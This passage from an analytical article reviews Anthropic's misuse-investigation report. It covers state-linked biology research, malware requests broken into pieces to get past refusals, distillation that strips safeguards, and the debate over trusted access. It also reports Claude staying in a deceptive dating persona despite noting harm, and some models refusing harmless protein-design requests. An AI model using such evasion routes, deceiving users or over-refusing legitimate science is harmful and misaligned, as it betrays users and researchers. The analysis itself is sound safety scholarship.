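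### Five biology cases

The biology cases are more ambiguous because each could have been legitimate research. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and wrote of the people involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

| Subject | What the researcher wanted | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for work that would make the virus more harmful | A classifier blocked the request |
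| Bird flu | Help over several weeks with planning, analysis and writing | Classifiers confined the work to two weak models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application about how the viruses disable immune defences | Nothing; Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and a program to improve them | Very little |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports on the work | Very little |

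In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. The research might have led to a vaccine, but the application named a military research institute as the site of the work, so investigators looked further. They found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform's developer considered these scientists important customers, and when Claude wouldn't answer their requests, it sent them to another company's model.

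Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and helped to take down the network, but the operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also progressed, and Claude later helped edit papers describing it. Those papers stressed the functions that the modified virus had lost instead of the ones it had gained. The block therefore stopped one request but was only a fairly small obstacle to the research programme.

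The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block this subject, so all the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models gave mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have given. If that is right, the classifiers considerably reduced the uplift, though the researcher could still use Claude for the work.

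Of the biology cases, this one also comes closest to testing misuse training by itself. Anthropic had been offering Sonnet 4 with little protection beyond its harmlessness training, which didn't stop a persistent specialist from using the model for weeks. The model may have declined some of the messages, since Anthropic gives no count of refusals. And if the research was what it appeared to be, helping with much of it wasn't an error. But the model's lack of knowledge, rather than its refusals, seems to have limited the harm.

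In the remaining cases, the work went ahead because it looked legitimate and fell outside the purpose of the classifiers, which Anthropic designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The orthopoxvirus application was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and backup plans. The person had access to a high-containment laboratory and could presumably have written the application unaided, so Claude mainly saved them weeks of expert work.

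The venom project aimed at painkillers and antidepressants, and the researcher cited articles about the dual-use risks of such work. But its catalogue covered molecules that paralyse as well as molecules that relieve pain. The toxin researcher also described mostly medical goals, but told Claude to keep the identity of some agents vague in progress reports for a national research programme. That instruction might lead a human investigator to ask questions, though the researcher could have had an innocent reason for it, such as protecting an unpublished discovery.

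Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, so it didn't need to decide whether their science was dangerous. If they had worked in a supported country, their accounts might well still be open. The two bans therefore provide almost no evidence of how the company would handle a domestic weapons programme.

### Nine refusals out of ten

One case in the investigation involved malware, which is software meant to damage or spy on computers. An Iranian user, working through free accounts, wanted tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user divided the work into smaller pieces.

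A 90% refusal rate is worse than it sounds for requests this open, since ten independent requests would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one answer. Anthropic's own tests of openly harmful requests give much higher refusal rates, perhaps because a determined user writes harder requests than a test designer does. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so we know that it was lower than 90% but not whether it was, say, 80% or 10%.

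This approach is also easier with malware than with biology, because a programmer can run each piece of code and find out immediately whether it works. The conventional weapons cases are more like malware than biology in this respect, since much of that work was also software.

Other parts of the investigation show more clearly what the trained model does. In the Central African Republic, a Russian propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have protected someone, but the user carried on with a milder version of the propaganda.

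A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. In a few of the exchanges investigators sampled, better recognition of harm wouldn't have helped, because Claude wrote in its reasoning that the user was being harmed, for instance when someone disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character anyway.

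### Why these cases are hard to generalise from

Anthropic rarely separates the effect of trained refusals from that of other safeguards. It credits classifiers in the chikungunya and bird-flu cases, and the model itself for the nine-in-ten refusal rate. In the Yemen case, it mentions only "safeguards". Readers have to guess what human feedback contributed, based on the date, the model and the subject.

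The cases also include only people Anthropic caught. A more careful team might not have left flagged content, a military address or coordinates in Donetsk. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new rather than typical, so we can't use them to estimate how often organised groups try this or how often they succeed. A broader 30-day search of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

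Anthropic has its own interests in publishing these cases. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after one of its researchers had announced his resignation over AI companies' lack of responsibility. Describing misuse of its own product is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also shows off the company's investigators, supports the case for keeping American models out of China, and makes products with fewer safeguards look irresponsible. The cases may still be true, but outsiders should check them, and can't do so while the names and agents are secret.

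Some cases have more outside support than others. A group that investigates Russian mercenaries supplied the tip about the Central African Republic and confirmed who was involved. Microsoft had separately described a hacking method that appears in another case. For the weapons and biology cases, the nearest equivalent is that two former officials read the report before publication.

Two former officials went further than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya research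 that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn it into a weapon. Weber and Monarez know the history of such programmes well and may be right, but the published evidence supports only Klein's account.

Reports from other companies don't fill the gap, because their conclusions are about online operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) said the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, not gaining new offensive abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise found productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and malware in late 2025. The distinction between speed and ability is less clear for a group without software engineers, because they couldn't realistically do work that would take them ten years without AI.

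OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two propaganda campaigns and no weapons work. In one example of partial help, a user asked for a system to monitor people's online opinions, and ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but no ideas for collecting it. The report doesn't mention the poison and bioweapon requests that the Wall Street Journal revealed a month later, so the topics of a company's public reports are a poor guide to what its staff have seen.

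As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. If that is right, there are no published cases from other companies to compare with Anthropic's biology cases. Future cases would be much easier to compare if companies all reported how many requests the user made, how many the model refused, how many a classifier blocked, and what the user still got.

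### Who should be allowed to use the strongest biology models

Anthropic concludes from the last three biology cases that a company can offer the most advanced biological abilities safely only through trusted access. The company would keep filters for the most dangerous content, check users' accounts and institutions, and store enough data to detect misuse. Weber agrees, and told Volz that only trusted researchers should have such tools. He argues that scientists in Russia, China and North Korea in particular shouldn't have them, because those countries are still developing biological weapons.

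The cases support part of this, since a classifier that blocked all toxin research would block painkillers too.

The people behind the five research efforts were working scientists, and their credentials would have counted in their favour in a vetting process. The bird-flu researcher had a credible institution, and the orthopoxvirus application came from a laboratory with official high-containment facilities. Vetting would have excluded them because of their country, and perhaps a military connection. Trusted access on those terms is largely a policy about which governments to trust, and it would do little about a secret programme under a trusted government. It would also exclude the people behind most of the 35 research efforts, who were doing ordinary civilian science.

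Vetting also burdens scientists who would eventually pass, because they have to apply, wait and let a company keep records of their unpublished work. Large universities can assign someone to handle this, but a two-person start-up or a hospital in a poor country may go without access. Biologists have good reason to be wary, because some Claude models refused many harmless protein-design requests.

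The blog essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues most bluntly against restrictions. It says that an imagined catastrophe doesn't justify a rule, and that policy should rest on data and careful study. It adds that limits would delay access to the most advanced abilities by less than a year, because Chinese models exist.

The essay's demand for data is reasonable, and Anthropic's cases only partly meet it. They show that state-linked scientists want these models enough to get around regional blocks, but not that anyone came closer to a biological weapon. Anthropic itself says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat. However, the kind of evidence the essay seems to call for might arrive only after an attack. Waiting for it would be unwise with a pathogen that spreads, so some precaution is justified on weaker evidence than we would require for restricting, say, programming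 tools.

The essay's point about Chinese models is stronger. The chikungunya case supports it, because the platform sent blocked requests elsewhere. The bird-flu case is evidence against it, because the researcher's alternative was noticeably worse. A delay of some months in each generation of models is worth having if developers of vaccines and defences can use the better model in the meantime. That requires vetting to be quick and to readily approve people who study dangerous organisms.

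Anthropic's August update, which loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, mainly helped non-specialists such as patients and students. According to Park, writing for the news site Forkast, Anthropic retrained the classifier to distinguish everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results from dual-use research. Park also points out that on the same day, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute published work in which they used their Evo models to design functional viral genomes, so a scientist who can use specialised tools has options besides a chatbot.

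The company alone decides how strict any of this should be. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar complaining that the country is relying on AI corporations to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. An official body could at least hear appeals from scientists whom a company had turned away, since companies have little commercial reason to handle those appeals well.

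Trusted access is also much less suited to conventional weapons than to biological ones. Only a limited number of people need help modifying a dangerous virus, but software that steers an aircraft, tracks an object in a video or compares suppliers' prices has millions of legitimate users, and a company can't vet them all. The practical options for such software are probably trained refusals for obvious requests, classifiers run on whole projects, and investigators who read what the classifiers flag.

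### Copying a model without its safeguards

How long any restriction lasts depends partly on how easily other developers can copy the restricted model. They can copy it by distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for secretly distilling somebody else's model on a large scale.

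Since February 2026, the company has attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba between May and July, and more than 23 million by Moonshot. The developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using tools.

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse don't carry over to a copy trained on its answers. Classifiers and account bans don't carry over because they were never part of the model. A copy could learn to refuse if the collected answers included enough refusals, but a developer who collects millions of programming answers will pick up few refusals about weapons. The copy may still become better at weapons work, because it also learns general reasoning, which is useful for almost everything. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous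 abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. It didn't publish figures for this, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

If a copy of Claude loses Claude's safeguards, its developer can add others. But the copy's refusals won't last if the developer publishes the model's parameters and users retrain it.

Strong safeguards may slow the copying of dangerous skills. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems, but gave up after finding that the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, explicitly because they thought the safeguards on those models were weaker. The protection was therefore only as good as the safeguards on the least protected model that could still do the job, and one of the two models Zhipu switched to belonged to a competitor.

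Anthropic has a commercial motive for accusing its rivals of copying, but it isn't the only company to complain. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a report from 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

The copying has also made it unclear which model people are using. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users. Anyone who measured Kimi's refusals through Moonshot's service during those days may have been measuring Claude's.
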